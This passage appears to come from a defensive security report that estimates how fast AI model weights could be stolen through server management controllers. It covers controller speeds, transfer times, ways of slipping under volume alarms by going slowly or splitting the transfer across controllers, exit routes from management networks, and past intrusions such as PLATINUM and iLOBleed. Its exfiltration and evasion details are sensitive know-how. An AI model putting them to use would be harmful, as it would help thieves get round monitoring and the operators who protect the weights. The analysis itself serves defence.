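| AST2600 | Two Cortex-A7 cores | 1.2 GHz |
| AST2700 | Two or four Cortex-A35 cores (sources differ) | 1.6 GHz |

These processors are modest; the Cortex-A7 design was also used in the Raspberry Pi 2, a hobbyist computer from 2015. Lin and ServeTheHome both report that the AST2700 has four cores. An ASPEED engineer's proposed code for the chip, Chen (2026), in *[PATCH v2 2/5] arm*, describes a dual-core processor but lists four cores. The code covers a family that also includes the AST2720 and AST2750, so the number of cores may vary between models.

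All four generations have gigabit Ethernet hardware, which can nominally send 1,000 Mbps. Whether a controller can reach that speed depends mostly on its processor, which has to divide the file into packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, copy the data into a buffer, number the packets, process the recipient's acknowledgements and resend anything that goes missing. A terabyte takes nearly 700 million packets. At 70 Mbps, the controller has to send about 6,000 of them a second.

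Each packet also needs a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that lets the recipient detect errors. Network hardware often calculates it, but the AST2400's hardware can't do so correctly, so the processor has to.

Encrypting the weights would add to the controller's work. If encryption took 20 processor cycles per byte, encrypting 70 Mbps of data would take 175 million cycles per second, or 44% of an AST2400's capacity and 22% of an AST2500's. The actual number of cycles depends on the encryption method and the chip, and some controllers have separate hardware for encryption. If software on the host had already encrypted the data, the controller would only have to pass it on.

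There seems to be no public measurement of how much encryption slows a controller's uploads. The speeds below come from tests that sent unencrypted data generated by the test program, so they don't account for the work of encrypting weights or fetching them from the host. A real theft might therefore be slower.

### Measured speeds over NC-SI

Intel carried out its 2013 tests after customers complained that virtual disks were slow. The engineer used two servers released in 2012 that were identical apart from their network cards, one from Intel and the other from a competitor. Each server's controller exchanged data over NC-SI with another computer on a 1 Gbps switch. A program called iperf sent as much data as it could for 60 seconds and recorded the speed every second.

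In the four outbound tests with the controllers' default settings, average speeds ranged from 69 to 74 Mbps. Speeds were similar whether the receiving computer ran Windows or Linux. Second-by-second speeds varied between 35 and 83 Mbps, partly because the network was also carrying other traffic. Repeating a test could change the result by as much as 5 Mbps.

When Intel replaced the controller with a computer that had a full-size server processor, the same link carried nearly 100 Mbps. Intel therefore attributed the lower speed to the controller's processor, which is small and not designed for network performance.

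Intel also measured normal management traffic. Remote consoles used much less than 10 Mbps, and a program that sent IPMI requests as fast as the controller could answer them produced the 0.06 Mbps mentioned earlier. The rates were low because these tasks need little bandwidth. Each IPMI exchange is small, and the controller waits for the next request before sending more. When the same hardware had a continuous stream to send, it ran more than 1,000 times faster than that.

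An AST2600 can get close to the link's maximum speed. In a discussion of a Linux network driver, Stanley (2022), in *[PATCH net v3] net* reported averages of about 92 Mbps over NC-SI when the network hardware calculated the checksums and 90 Mbps when the processor did. Stanley did not specify the direction, but the checksum setting affects packets that the controller sends, so these are probably outbound speeds. Packet headers and the gaps between packets take up about 5% of a 100 Mbps link, so a newer processor could send data only slightly faster over it.

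### Measured speeds over faster connections

The best figures above 100 Mbps come from OpenBMC developers testing a rewritten network driver. Le Goater (2017), in *[PATCH] net/ftgmac100* first measured about 76 Mbps on an AST2500 and 32 Mbps on an AST2400. Another developer, Benjamin Herrenschmidt, suggested removing debugging options, which use processor time, from the controller's operating system. After removing them, Le Goater got close to 400 Mbps on the AST2500. Herrenschmidt reported about 200 Mbps on a different machine with an AST2400, after manually adjusting the timing of its network connection.

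A controller can't reach 400 Mbps over a 100 Mbps NC-SI link, so the AST2500 must have been using a faster connection. The developers also measured how fast the controller received data, which is an unreliable guide to how fast it can send. With default settings, Intel's controllers sent about 70 Mbps to either a Linux or a Windows computer, but received about 64 Mbps from the Linux computer and only 8 Mbps from the Windows one. An AST2500 could plausibly send at 400 Mbps through a dedicated gigabit port, but nobody appears to have published a test.

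There also seem to be no public speed tests of newer chips, either the AST2600 on a dedicated port or the AST2700 on any port. Processors sold for other uses allow a rough comparison. In Microchip's *Network Metrics*, the fastest board, the SAMA7G54, receives up to 521 Mbps. It has one Cortex-A7 core and the AST2600 has two, so the AST2600 should be able to reach several hundred megabits per second. The AST2700 has faster cores and might nearly fill a gigabit port. For planning, a defender could reasonably treat 1,000 Mbps as the upper limit for a controller with one gigabit connection.

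### The effect of distance

Intel ran its tests over a local network, where acknowledgements come back almost immediately, but the computer receiving stolen weights might be on another continent. TCP, the usual protocol for reliable transfers, limits how much unacknowledged data a sender can have in transit, so a longer round trip can slow the transfer. With a limit of 16 kilobytes and a round trip of a tenth of a second, a single connection could carry at most about 1.3 Mbps, and a terabyte would take over two months.

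A limit of 16 kilobytes is realistic, since Intel set it on its test controllers to stop them from overloading the network card. Those controllers still sent about 62 Mbps over the local network. An attacker who had taken over a controller could change such settings, so distance is not a dependable defence. But the attacker might get much lower speeds than those in these tests unless they first adjusted the controller's software.

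Hardware faults can have a similar effect. The discussion in which Stanley reported the AST2600 speeds began with a complaint about slow transfers over long distances. Engineers traced the problem to the chip's network hardware, which produced wrong checksums over NC-SI for packets of certain sizes. A recipient discards a packet with a wrong checksum, so the controller has to send it again. The proposed fix was to have the processor calculate the checksums, which lowers the speed by about 2 Mbps.

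### How large are model files?

The leading developers of closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best available guide to how much data a thief would have to move.

The largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, according to 刘's *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (2026). It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, released in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the size of K3.1 Pro as 2.8 trillion parameters.

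File size also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the company trained the earlier version to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes.

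That is 11% more than the simple calculation gives. Formats with 4-bit weights also store scaling factors, which convert groups of 4-bit values back to their proper range, and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The actual file size, where available, gives a better estimate than the parameter count.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has fewer parameters (2.4 trillion), but its standard files are larger because they use 16 bits per parameter. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, lists their size as 4.45 tebibytes, or about 4.9 terabytes.

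One terabyte is also a realistic size for a large model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has one trillion parameters and takes up 959 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of another one-trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The best closed models could be larger or smaller than these.

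### Transfer times

The basic calculation is:

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ rate

A model with two trillion parameters at 16 bits each contains 32 trillion bits, or 4 terabytes. Sending it at 70 million bits per second would take about 457,000 seconds, or 5.3 days. For a file of known size, the time in seconds is the number of bytes times eight, divided by the rate in bits per second.

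The table applies this to one terabyte, the published files of Kimi K3, and a 4-terabyte model. It assumes the controller sends at a constant speed without interruption.

| Rate | What the rate represents | 1 TB | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 4 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 Mbps | Rapid IPMI requests and replies | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 17 years |
| 10 Mbps | More than a remote console normally uses | 9.3 days | 14 days | 37 days |
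| 70 Mbps | Sending over NC-SI, 2013 | 32 hours | 50 hours | 5.3 days |
| 92 Mbps | AST2600 over NC-SI, 2022 | 24 hours | 38 hours | 4 days |
| 400 Mbps | AST2500 receiving data, 2017 | 5.6 hours | 8.7 hours | 22 hours |
| 1,000 Mbps | Nominal speed of a gigabit port | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 8.9 hours |

A controller limited to the rate of normal IPMI traffic would be useless for stealing a model of this size. At the speeds engineers have measured for bulk transfers, the theft would take between a few hours and about five days. The controller's age matters much less than whether the attacker is willing to use the connection's full capacity.

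The times in the table also assume that the controller can obtain the weights fast enough. A 4-terabyte model would take 46 days at the 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbps) measured on iLO 4, however fast the network connection was. The times for 70 Mbps and above are therefore realistic only if software on the host supplies the data over a fast internal link, or if the controller can read memory much faster.

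### Using many controllers at once

If 100 compromised controllers each sent data at 70 Mbps, their combined rate would be 7,000 Mbps. They could move 4 terabytes in about 76 minutes, with each sending 40 gigabytes.

They could do this only if the rest of the network were fast enough. A management network carries little traffic, so its operator may connect it to the rest of the site through a single 1 Gbps uplink. Fifteen controllers sending at 70 Mbps would fill that uplink. If 100 controllers shared it equally, each would get 10 Mbps, and the 4-terabyte transfer would take 8.9 hours, the same time a single controller would need if it could fill the uplink alone.

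Filling the uplink would also make remote consoles freeze and virtual disks slow down or stop responding, and administrators might start looking for the cause. If the controllers share the servers' network ports, their traffic would go through the servers' main network, which usually has far more capacity, so the management uplink would not necessarily limit it.

Adding controllers helps the attacker most when something inside the server is the slowest step. If each controller could read memory at only 8 Mbps, 100 of them could together send 800 Mbps through the same uplink, moving 4 terabytes in about 11 hours instead of the 46 days a single controller would need. However, each controller would need access to its own share of the weights, and every extra machine would increase the risk of discovery.

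### Stealing a smaller copy

Reducing the precision of the weights makes a model smaller, usually with little loss of quality. Developers do this to run models on fewer accelerators, but it would also shorten a thief's transfer. The table shows the sizes that vLLM lists for versions of Qwen3.8, converted to terabytes, and how long each would take to send at 70 Mbps.

| Version of Qwen3.8 | Size | Time at 70 Mbps |
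|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.9 TB | 6.5 days |
| 8-bit | 2.5 TB | 3.3 days |
| 4-bit, for NVIDIA accelerators | 1.45 TB | 46 hours |
| 4-bit, with parts of the model removed | 1.14 TB | 36 hours |

NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) describes another 4-bit copy, about 2.5 times smaller than the original, and compares the two on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The smaller copy scored slightly higher on five of them. On the sixth, a set of difficult exam questions called HLE, it scored 40.6%, compared with 41.4% for the original. For someone who only wanted to use the model, the 4-bit copy would be nearly as good as the original. A state that intended to train the model further might still accept a longer transfer to get the 16-bit weights.

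If the developer already serves customers with a low-precision version of the model, the attacker can take that one. Otherwise, the attacker has to make one before sending it. This doesn't require a machine that can hold the entire model. A volunteer who published an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8 converted it one piece at a time (dudeman2512, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*). But the conversion means running an extra program on a host that can read the weights, since the controller's own processor would be poorly suited to the job. That gives host-based monitoring another chance to detect the theft.

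Kimi K3's published weights are already at 4 bits, so an attacker could not cut them to a quarter of their size in the same way. As more developers train models for low precision from the start, attackers will have less to gain from reducing the precision further.

Ordinary lossless compression, which preserves every number exactly, saves less because it relies on patterns and repetition, and trained weights have relatively little of either. It can typically reduce 16-bit weights by about 30%, which would shorten the 4-terabyte transfer at 70 Mbps from 5.3 days to 3.7. It usually saves much less on weights already at 4 bits, and hardly anything on encrypted data.

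Compression also takes processor time, which a controller has little of. If the controller could compress data at only 20 Mbps, compression would slow an upload that could otherwise run at 70 Mbps. An attacker would probably do better to compress the weights on the host, though this carries the same risk of detection as converting them there.

Qwen3.8 contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word or part of a word. The smallest version in the table leaves out some of these experts, chosen by measuring how much each contributed. An attacker whose transfer stopped three-quarters of the way through would not have chosen what to leave out, and would probably be missing parts the model needed. Stopping a transfer before the end can therefore still prevent the attacker from getting a usable model.

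### How slowly would the attacker have to go?

An attacker could send data more slowly to avoid triggering volume alarms, but the size of a model limits how slow the transfer can be. The following table gives the average rate needed to finish within each period.

| Time available | Rate for 1 TB | Rate for 4 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 93 Mbps | 370 Mbps |
| One week | 13 Mbps | 53 Mbps |
| 30 days | 3.1 Mbps | 12 Mbps |
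| One year | 0.25 Mbps | 1 Mbps |

Sending one terabyte, even over a year, would require about four times the traffic of Intel's IPMI test, which sent requests as quickly as the controller could answer. A normal monitoring system might check each sensor once a minute, so the transfer would exceed everyday traffic by even more.

A remote console provides better cover because it can use several megabits per second. Sending one terabyte in 30 days would take an average of 3.1 Mbps, which by rate alone could pass for a console session. But administrators tend to open a console for minutes or hours to fix a problem. A session that ran day and night for a month would be unusual, especially if nobody had logged in. An hour at 10 Mbps transfers 4.5 gigabytes, so a terabyte would take more than 220 such hours.

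Splitting the transfer among many controllers lowers the rate for each one. To move 4 terabytes in 30 days, 100 controllers would each have to average 0.12 Mbps, or about 1.3 gigabytes a day. This is twice the rate of the rapid IPMI test, and an alarm set at 1 Mbps per controller would miss it. The total would still be 12 Mbps, all of which would have to leave the site. A defender who added up the controllers' traffic over days or weeks would have a much better chance of finding the transfer than one who looked only for short peaks on individual ports.

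A slow transfer also leaves more time for something to go wrong. An administrator might update the controller's firmware, replace the server, or cut off the connection by changing a network rule. The developer might move the model to other machines. The attacker could resume an interrupted transfer, but only while they could still reach a copy of the same weights.

The model may also be out of date before the transfer ends. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after releasing the weights of Kimi K3, so a year-long theft of K3 would have finished long after its successor was announced. A state with no comparable model might accept a month's delay.

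### Code and keys are much smaller

These limits depend on the size of the weights, and other valuable secrets are much smaller. One gigabyte of source code would take about 37 hours to send at 0.06 Mbps and less than two minutes at 70 Mbps. Code can often be compressed to a quarter of its size or less, which would cut the slower transfer to about nine hours.

Some research secrets are smaller still. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey one, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the techniques that improve AI systems (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A ten-kilobyte file containing such an idea would take just over a second to send at 0.06 Mbps. A thief would not even need a controller if a person could repeat the idea to someone outside.

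A typical 32-byte decryption key would take about four thousandths of a second to send at the same rate, and the transfer would be too small to notice among ordinary management messages. The controller could take much longer to find the key. A full search of two terabytes of server memory at 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days, though knowing roughly where the software stored the key would shorten the search.

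At 1 Mbps, a 4-terabyte model would take about a year to send, but a gigabyte of code would take just over two hours. A limit on the amount of data leaving the management network would therefore protect weights far better than it would protect code or keys.

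## Where can data go once it is on the management network?

Data that a controller sends to a management switch has left the server but not the site. To reach an attacker elsewhere, it also needs egress, a path from the management network out of the site. In NVIDIA's published designs for AI clusters, the management network has fast links to the rest of the site, and the customer decides what can travel beyond them.

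Controllers usually have private IP addresses, which work only inside an organisation. For a controller's packet to reach the internet, a router needs a route there, usually a default route, which it uses for any address not listed in its table. A device at the edge of the site has to replace the private address with a public one, and any firewall there has to let the packet through. Replies also need a way back, because a TCP transfer stalls without acknowledgements. If any of this is missing, the attacker needs another machine that can reach both the controller and the internet.

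### The management network in an NVIDIA cluster

The leading AI developers do not publish plans of their management networks. The best public guides are reference architectures, which are detailed plans that a manufacturer offers customers to copy or adapt. NVIDIA publishes one for DGX SuperPOD, its large AI cluster, and says it uses the same architecture for its own AI research (NVIDIA, 2025). Other companies' sites may be quite different, especially if they design their own servers.

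This plan uses the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 accelerators in 18 server trays. Each server tray has its own controller and two BlueField network cards, which have a controller each. The rack's nine NVLink switch trays, which connect the accelerators to one another, and its eight power shelves also have one controller each. The rack has about 70 controllers in total, and only 18 of them are the servers' own.

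All these controllers connect to the management network. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the storage systems, network switches, management servers and power distribution units connect to it too. Unless the operator divides the network, a compromised controller could reach thousands of other devices, some with better outside connections than its own. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* (2026) describes a larger design for cloud companies, with up to 64 groups of 1,152 accelerators and one management network for the whole data centre. At four accelerators per tray, the full-size design has more than 18,000 trays.

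NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* gives the speeds for a related design that uses GB300 racks. Each tray has three 1 Gbps management connections, or 54 per rack. They lead to two rack switches, each with 48 ports at 1 Gbps and four at 100 Gbps. Each switch uses two of its 100 Gbps ports as uplinks to the site's core network. NVIDIA says these uplinks are meant to let operators bring services such as management and monitoring together.

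If all 48 of a switch's 1 Gbps ports sent data at full speed, they would use less than a quarter of its 200 Gbps uplink capacity. In a cluster built this way, the rack uplinks would not slow down a theft that used many controllers. The controllers or a slower link further out would set the limit.

### BlueField's shared management socket

A BlueField card has a controller and Arm processors that run their own operating system. Both need access to the management network, but they share one socket. NVIDIA's *OOB Network 3-Port Switch Control* (2023) describes a small switch on the card that connects the socket, the controller and the Arm processors. An operator can reserve the socket for the controller, and the setting survives a power cycle. The internal connection between the controller and the Arm processors stays open even when the socket is reserved.

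The Arm processors also work on the production network. In NVIDIA's plan for its newer DGX Rubin NVL8 system, described in a later edition of *Network Fabrics*, they handle the server's storage traffic. When the server loads a model from shared storage, the weights therefore pass through a card that is also connected to the management network. An attacker who controlled the Arm processors could in principle send data out through the management socket without involving the server's own controller. If the weights were encrypted on the storage network, the attacker would also need the key.

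Reserving the socket for the card's controller makes this harder. But that controller also manages the switch, so the setting offers little protection if the attacker has compromised both.

### Links to the rest of the site

In the GB200 plan, the management network has its own rack switches, but these connect to the same larger switches that carry storage and other cluster traffic. Management traffic crosses the larger switches on a VXLAN, a virtual network that runs over shared equipment. Beyond the rack, the separation therefore depends on how the operator configures the switches, and a mistake could connect the management network to one that was meant to be separate.

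The Rubin plan gives the management network its own larger switches too, and NVIDIA describes the result as "physically and logically isolated". But the same document describes the storage and management networks as virtual networks sharing physical equipment. An operator would have to check the cabling to find out how much they share.

Customers connect a GB200 cluster to their own network over at least two 100 Gbps links. The cluster's routers announce routes for the management network to the customer's routers, so administrators elsewhere in the company can log in to the controllers. The same routes would carry replies back to a controller that had contacted an outside machine.

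The Rubin plan calls for a separate uplink used only for management, and puts the default route on the main uplink. A controller would therefore have a path to the customer's network, but could reach the internet only if the customer added a default route for the management network or allowed management traffic onto the main uplink. NVIDIA leaves customers responsible for their own routers and firewalls.

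The GB200 plan also includes a link to the building management system, which controls cooling and power. The routers announce that system's routes alongside those of the management network. Contractors who maintain cooling equipment often have remote access to such systems, so data could also leave through this link. An attacker would need rules that let a controller reach the building system, and a machine there with an outside connection.

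### Networks with no outside route

If neither the management network nor any machine on it has a link beyond the site, the data can't leave the site over the network. A compromised controller could still copy weights to another device on the same network, but someone would have to collect them in person.

Few large operators are likely to isolate their controllers this completely, because administrators need to manage thousands of machines without visiting them. NVIDIA's (2026) requirements for its cloud computing suppliers do not include complete isolation. Suppliers must put controllers on a restricted network, separated physically or by switch configuration, and isolate it from every network their customers can use. They must also block direct access from the public internet and general corporate networks. Administrators can enter only through a bastion, a gateway machine with extra protection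 against attack.

These rules mainly cover incoming connections. Another rule requires suppliers to filter all traffic at the network's edge, but it does not specify which outside addresses a controller may contact. A supplier could therefore route every administrator through a bastion and still allow controllers to make outgoing connections.

### Gateway machines

A gateway machine connects to both the management network and another network. NVIDIA's *Networking* describes one in the GB200 design, a head node that runs the cluster-management software. One of its connections leads to the controllers, switches and power shelves, and another leads to the company's network, or to the internet "if allowed".

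NVIDIA's *Management Servers* lists five management servers for a Rubin cluster. Two run the cluster manager and three run services for administrators. They connect to both the management network and the in-band network, which carries the cluster's software downloads and everyday control traffic. In the GB200 plan, the in-band network also provides internet access.

A machine with two network connections does not usually pass traffic between them unless an administrator has set it up to do so. If it does, a controller might be able to send data straight through it. Otherwise, the attacker would have to take over the machine and run a program on it to receive and forward the data.

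A compromised gateway could also store the weights, which the controllers don't have room for. Each management server in the Rubin plan has at least two 7.68-terabyte drives, enough to hold three copies of a 4-terabyte model. The controllers could send the weights to the gateway over several days, and the gateway could later send them out over a much faster connection.

A gateway is probably the exit most sites have, but it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. It is an ordinary server, so host-based monitoring can record what happens on it, and the attacker would lose the controller's concealment just as the data left the site. Anyone who controlled the cluster-management servers might also have easier ways to get the weights, since these servers install and manage the software on the compute trays.

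### Manufacturers' support and update services

Some controllers can contact their manufacturer over the internet. In *IP and ports* (2017), a discussion on HPE's user forum, a customer asked which outside addresses an iLO controller needed to reach for registration and remote support, so that they could open only those. The reply gave one HPE address, which the controller contacts on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

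HPE also offers a cloud service for managing servers. According to a reply to MattRyan (2022) on the same forum, an iLO connects to this service through a WebSocket, a two-way connection that can stay open for long periods. An operator who uses the service has to give the controllers a path to the internet.

How much an attacker can exploit a controller's internet access for firmware downloads depends on the firewall rule. If the rule allows only the manufacturer's address, the controller cannot connect directly to the attacker's server, and the attacker would have to find a way to misuse the manufacturer's service. If the rule allows port 443 to any address, the controller can connect directly to the attacker's server. Sites that download firmware centrally and install it themselves do not need to give controllers this access.

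### The production network

A controller that shares a network port with its server may be able to bypass the management network and use the server's own route out, if the server has one and the access rules allow the controller to use it. Clusters often need such a route. For example, the in-band network in the GB200 plan connects the cluster's services to outside software registries, code repositories and data sources.

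NVIDIA's plans connect the servers' controllers to the management network through dedicated ports, so a site that follows them should not have this exit. Moore recommends dedicated ports partly because sharing a port can leave a controller unexpectedly reachable from the public internet.

### Backup links for outages

Operators sometimes give the management network its own internet line or cellular connection so that they can still reach their equipment when the main network fails, as Facebook's (now Meta's) did during an outage.

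On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command to check the available capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command accidentally disconnected all the data centres, and a bug prevented an auditing tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into IP addresses, then became unreachable from the internet. Facebook (2021) reports that both its primary and out-of-band access were down, and that the loss of DNS broke many of its internal tools. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, and strict physical security there delayed them further.

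Facebook does not explain why its out-of-band access failed too. But the outage shows that a management network is least useful when it fails along with the equipment it is meant to recover. NVIDIA's Rubin plan includes separate management uplinks partly for disaster recovery, though a customer could connect them to a private network instead of the internet.

A backup link can be a good exit for an attacker because it bypasses the main network and possibly its firewall. The controller still needs a route to the device that provides the link. Some of these devices are serial console servers, which give administrators a text connection to switches and routers and may not carry other network traffic. If the operator switches the link on only during an outage, data can leave through it only then.

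The speed of the transfer also depends on the connection. A separate fibre line could carry data as fast as a controller could send it, but a cellular connection might be much slower. At an upload speed of 20 Mbps, sending a 4-terabyte model would take about 18 days. The transfer would probably also exceed the data allowance, so the operator might notice the bill.

Facebook concluded that its tighter security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. Operators face a similar choice with backup links, which make recovery easier but add more exits to protect.

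### How many controllers are exposed?

Public data covers how many controllers an attacker can reach and take over better than how many can send data to the internet. For the study presented in August 2026, Moore compiled a list of 170,869 internet addresses that appeared to belong to out-of-band devices, and 126,151 of them responded. Of those, about 66% (83,659) were baseboard management controllers and 22% were honeypots, decoys that imitate real devices to attract attackers. The scan also found 6,345 serial console servers.

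Moore ran the same tests on an anonymised sample of 130,448 devices inside corporate networks, nearly all of them controllers. The table shows the main results. For these, Moore uses a slightly smaller count of public devices.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Baseboard management controllers | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices open to takeover without credentials, through previously known flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
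| Devices open to takeover without credentials, including the new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The honeypots lower the public figure because Moore counts them in the total but does not test them for flaws. Without them, the share of public devices open to takeover would be roughly 29%, about the same as in the internal sample. Moore also warns of survivor bias in the public results. The easiest devices to attack may already have disappeared from the internet because someone broke into them or their owners disconnected them.

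These figures come from Moore's slides for Black Hat, a security conference. In Moore's slides for another conference, DEF CON, the share open to easy attack rises from 8% to 21% on the public internet and from 12% to 30% in the internal sample. The DEF CON figures include default and weak passwords, which may explain why they start higher. Including passwords doesn't explain why the final public figure is lower, but the two sets of slides also describe different sources for the public data. Both put the final share between a fifth and a third.

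Moore has a commercial interest in the problem as chief executive of runZero, which sells software for finding devices on a network. runZero's notice about the research includes a search that customers can run in its product to find affected devices. Moore has published the scanning tool, so other researchers can check the public results, but they would need access to the same networks to repeat the internal ones. Neither set of slides shows how many of the devices, if any, belong to AI clusters.

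The internal results indicate how easily an attacker already inside a company could take over its controllers, but not whether those controllers could send data out. A controller that answers a scan from the internet can at least send replies, so an attacker might be able to connect to it from outside and download data. However, a firewall can allow those replies while blocking any connection the controller tries to start.

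A controller behind a company firewall may be able to send data out even if it does not appear in an internet scan, just as a laptop on a home network can open websites although nobody on the internet can connect to it directly. To find out whether it can, an operator has to check the routes and firewall rules for outgoing traffic and test them from the management network.

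## Have management channels been used in real intrusions?

Attackers have used management hardware to hide their communications, keep access to a server after its operating system is reinstalled, wipe disks and deliver ransomware. There appears to be no public report of anyone using it to send out large amounts of stolen data or to steal model weights. The closest precedent is from 2017, when Microsoft reported that a hacking group was moving files through a management processor to avoid the host's firewall.

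News reports often describe any attack involving a controller as a compromise, a word that can cover four different outcomes. Control means operating the server through its controller. Persistence means keeping access after a repair such as reinstalling the operating system. Destruction means wiping the victim's data or making it unusable. Stealing weights would require bulk exfiltration, which means sending a large amount of data out of the organisation.

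| Case | Control | Persistence | Destruction | Bulk exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATINUM's file transfers through office computers, 2017 | Gained beforehand by other means | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| iLOBleed, malware inside HPE controllers, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Disks wiped | Not reported |
| JungleSec ransomware, 2018 | Yes | Not reported | Files encrypted | Not reported |
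| A flaw in AMI's controller firmware, 2025 | The flaw allows it | No details public | No details public | No details public |

### PLATINUM's hidden file transfers

PLATINUM is a hacking group that Microsoft first described in 2016, after attacks in South and Southeast Asia. Axios' *Notorious Platinum hacker group resurfaces* (2019) says that researchers believe a state sponsors it. The group's file-transfer tool originally used the computer's ordinary network connection, where a firewall on the host could block it. In June 2017, Microsoft's *PLATINUM continues to evolve, find ways to maintain invisibility* described a new version that used Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT).

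AMT does for office computers much of what a baseboard management controller does for servers. It runs on a small processor in the chipset, separate from the main processor, with its own operating system and network software. Its serial-over-LAN feature gives the host a virtual serial port, a simple text connection like the ones administrators once made with a cable. When a program on the host writes to this port, the management processor sends the data over the network.

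PLATINUM's tool sent files through this port. The host's operating system treated the transfer as writes to a serial device and opened no network connection for it. The management processor then put the data into packets and passed them to the network hardware, bypassing the host's firewall. Microsoft notes that the channel works even when networking is disabled on the host, as long as the computer is physically connected to the network. A server's controller bypasses the host's firewall for the same reason.

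The tool did not exploit a flaw in AMT. The feature is off by default, setting it up requires administrator rights on the computer, and each serial-over-LAN session requires a username and password. Microsoft did not know whether PLATINUM had set up AMT itself or stolen the credentials for computers that already used it. Either way, the group needed administrator rights first, so AMT gave it a way to hide on machines it had already taken over.

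Microsoft found the tool on only a handful of computers, in organisations in Southeast Asia, and did not explain how it found them. It said that its security software for Windows could distinguish the tool's use of the serial port from an administrator's. Microsoft was promoting its own product, but the claim is plausible because the program that wrote to the port ran on the host. An attacker who used host software to send weights to a controller would run the same risk of detection.

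The case is a weaker precedent for bulk theft. Microsoft said the tool worked inside networks that the group had already compromised, and did not report that stolen data left through this channel. In Microsoft's demonstration, the tool sent malware to a computer rather than taking data from it. Microsoft did not give a transfer speed. Physical serial ports commonly run at 115,200 bits per second. At that speed, transferring a terabyte would take more than two years, though a virtual port may be faster.

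The PLATINUM case shows that a capable group thought it worth building a tool to hide traffic from the host. Microsoft knew of no earlier malware that had used serial-over-LAN in this way.

### iLOBleed, malware inside the controller

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described an implant, which it named iLOBleed, that ran on the controller itself. Amnpardaz found it in HPE's iLO 4 while investigating several incidents that began in 2020. The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) calls it the first real-world malware found in iLO firmware.

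The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* explains that the rootkit was disguised as a module of the controller's firmware. It wiped the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system could lose everything again. It also blocked firmware updates while making them appear to install.

This disguise had a visible fault because the implant did not copy the changes HPE had made to the iLO login page between versions. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces an example in which the controller reported version 2.55 but still showed the login page from version 2.30. An administrator who checked only the version number would have believed the update had worked.

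Amnpardaz judged from the cost of the malware that a well-resourced group was responsible, but nobody has publicly identified the attackers. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, Amnpardaz indicated that the targets were in Iran but shared nothing else about them. It is also unclear how the attackers reached the controllers. They may have exploited old iLO firmware over the network or gone through hosts they had already taken over.

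HPE (2022) said it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 and that iLO 5, the next generation, did not have it. Eclypsium argues that some iLO 5 systems are still at risk, because an attacker may be able to replace their firmware with an older version. Updating the firmware is not enough if the controller still accepts downgrades.

None of these accounts mentions stolen data. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, writes that the attackers could "just as easily" have stolen data. That is an exaggeration for a large model, because attackers can use a controller to wipe a disk without moving its contents anywhere, but to steal the model they need a route out of the site and enough time to send all of it.

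### Ransomware through controllers

Criminals have used controllers to get into servers and encrypt their files for ransom. *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console* (Paganini, 2018) summarises what two victims told the news site BleepingComputer. One had left the manufacturer's default password on the controller. The other had disabled the administrator account, and the attackers may have used a flaw instead.

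In these attacks, the criminals restarted the server to gain full control of its operating system, then downloaded and ran an encryption program. They asked for 0.3 bitcoin, and many victims reportedly paid without getting a reply. The attackers got in through the controller, but the encryption ran on the host, where monitoring software could have recorded it. There is no report that they copied data out through the controller.

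Other criminals left their demands on the controllers. In 2018, an Iranian researcher made public a ransom notice on an HPE server demanding two bitcoin, according to iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals*. Eclypsium later examined 7,799 of HPE's iLO controllers on the public internet and found 44 with obvious signs of ransomware on their login screens. According to Moore's history of these attacks, the most exploited iLO flaw is CVE-2017-12542, from 2017.

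Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (July 2026) reports a similar notice, which researchers at the security company Lava found on an iLO 4 login page. It claimed that an attacker had encrypted the server's data and wanted 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker encrypted anything. The notice may also be years old, since an abandoned controller can display the same message indefinitely. The notice shows that someone gained enough control to edit the login page, but not that attacks on iLO 4 had increased in 2026.

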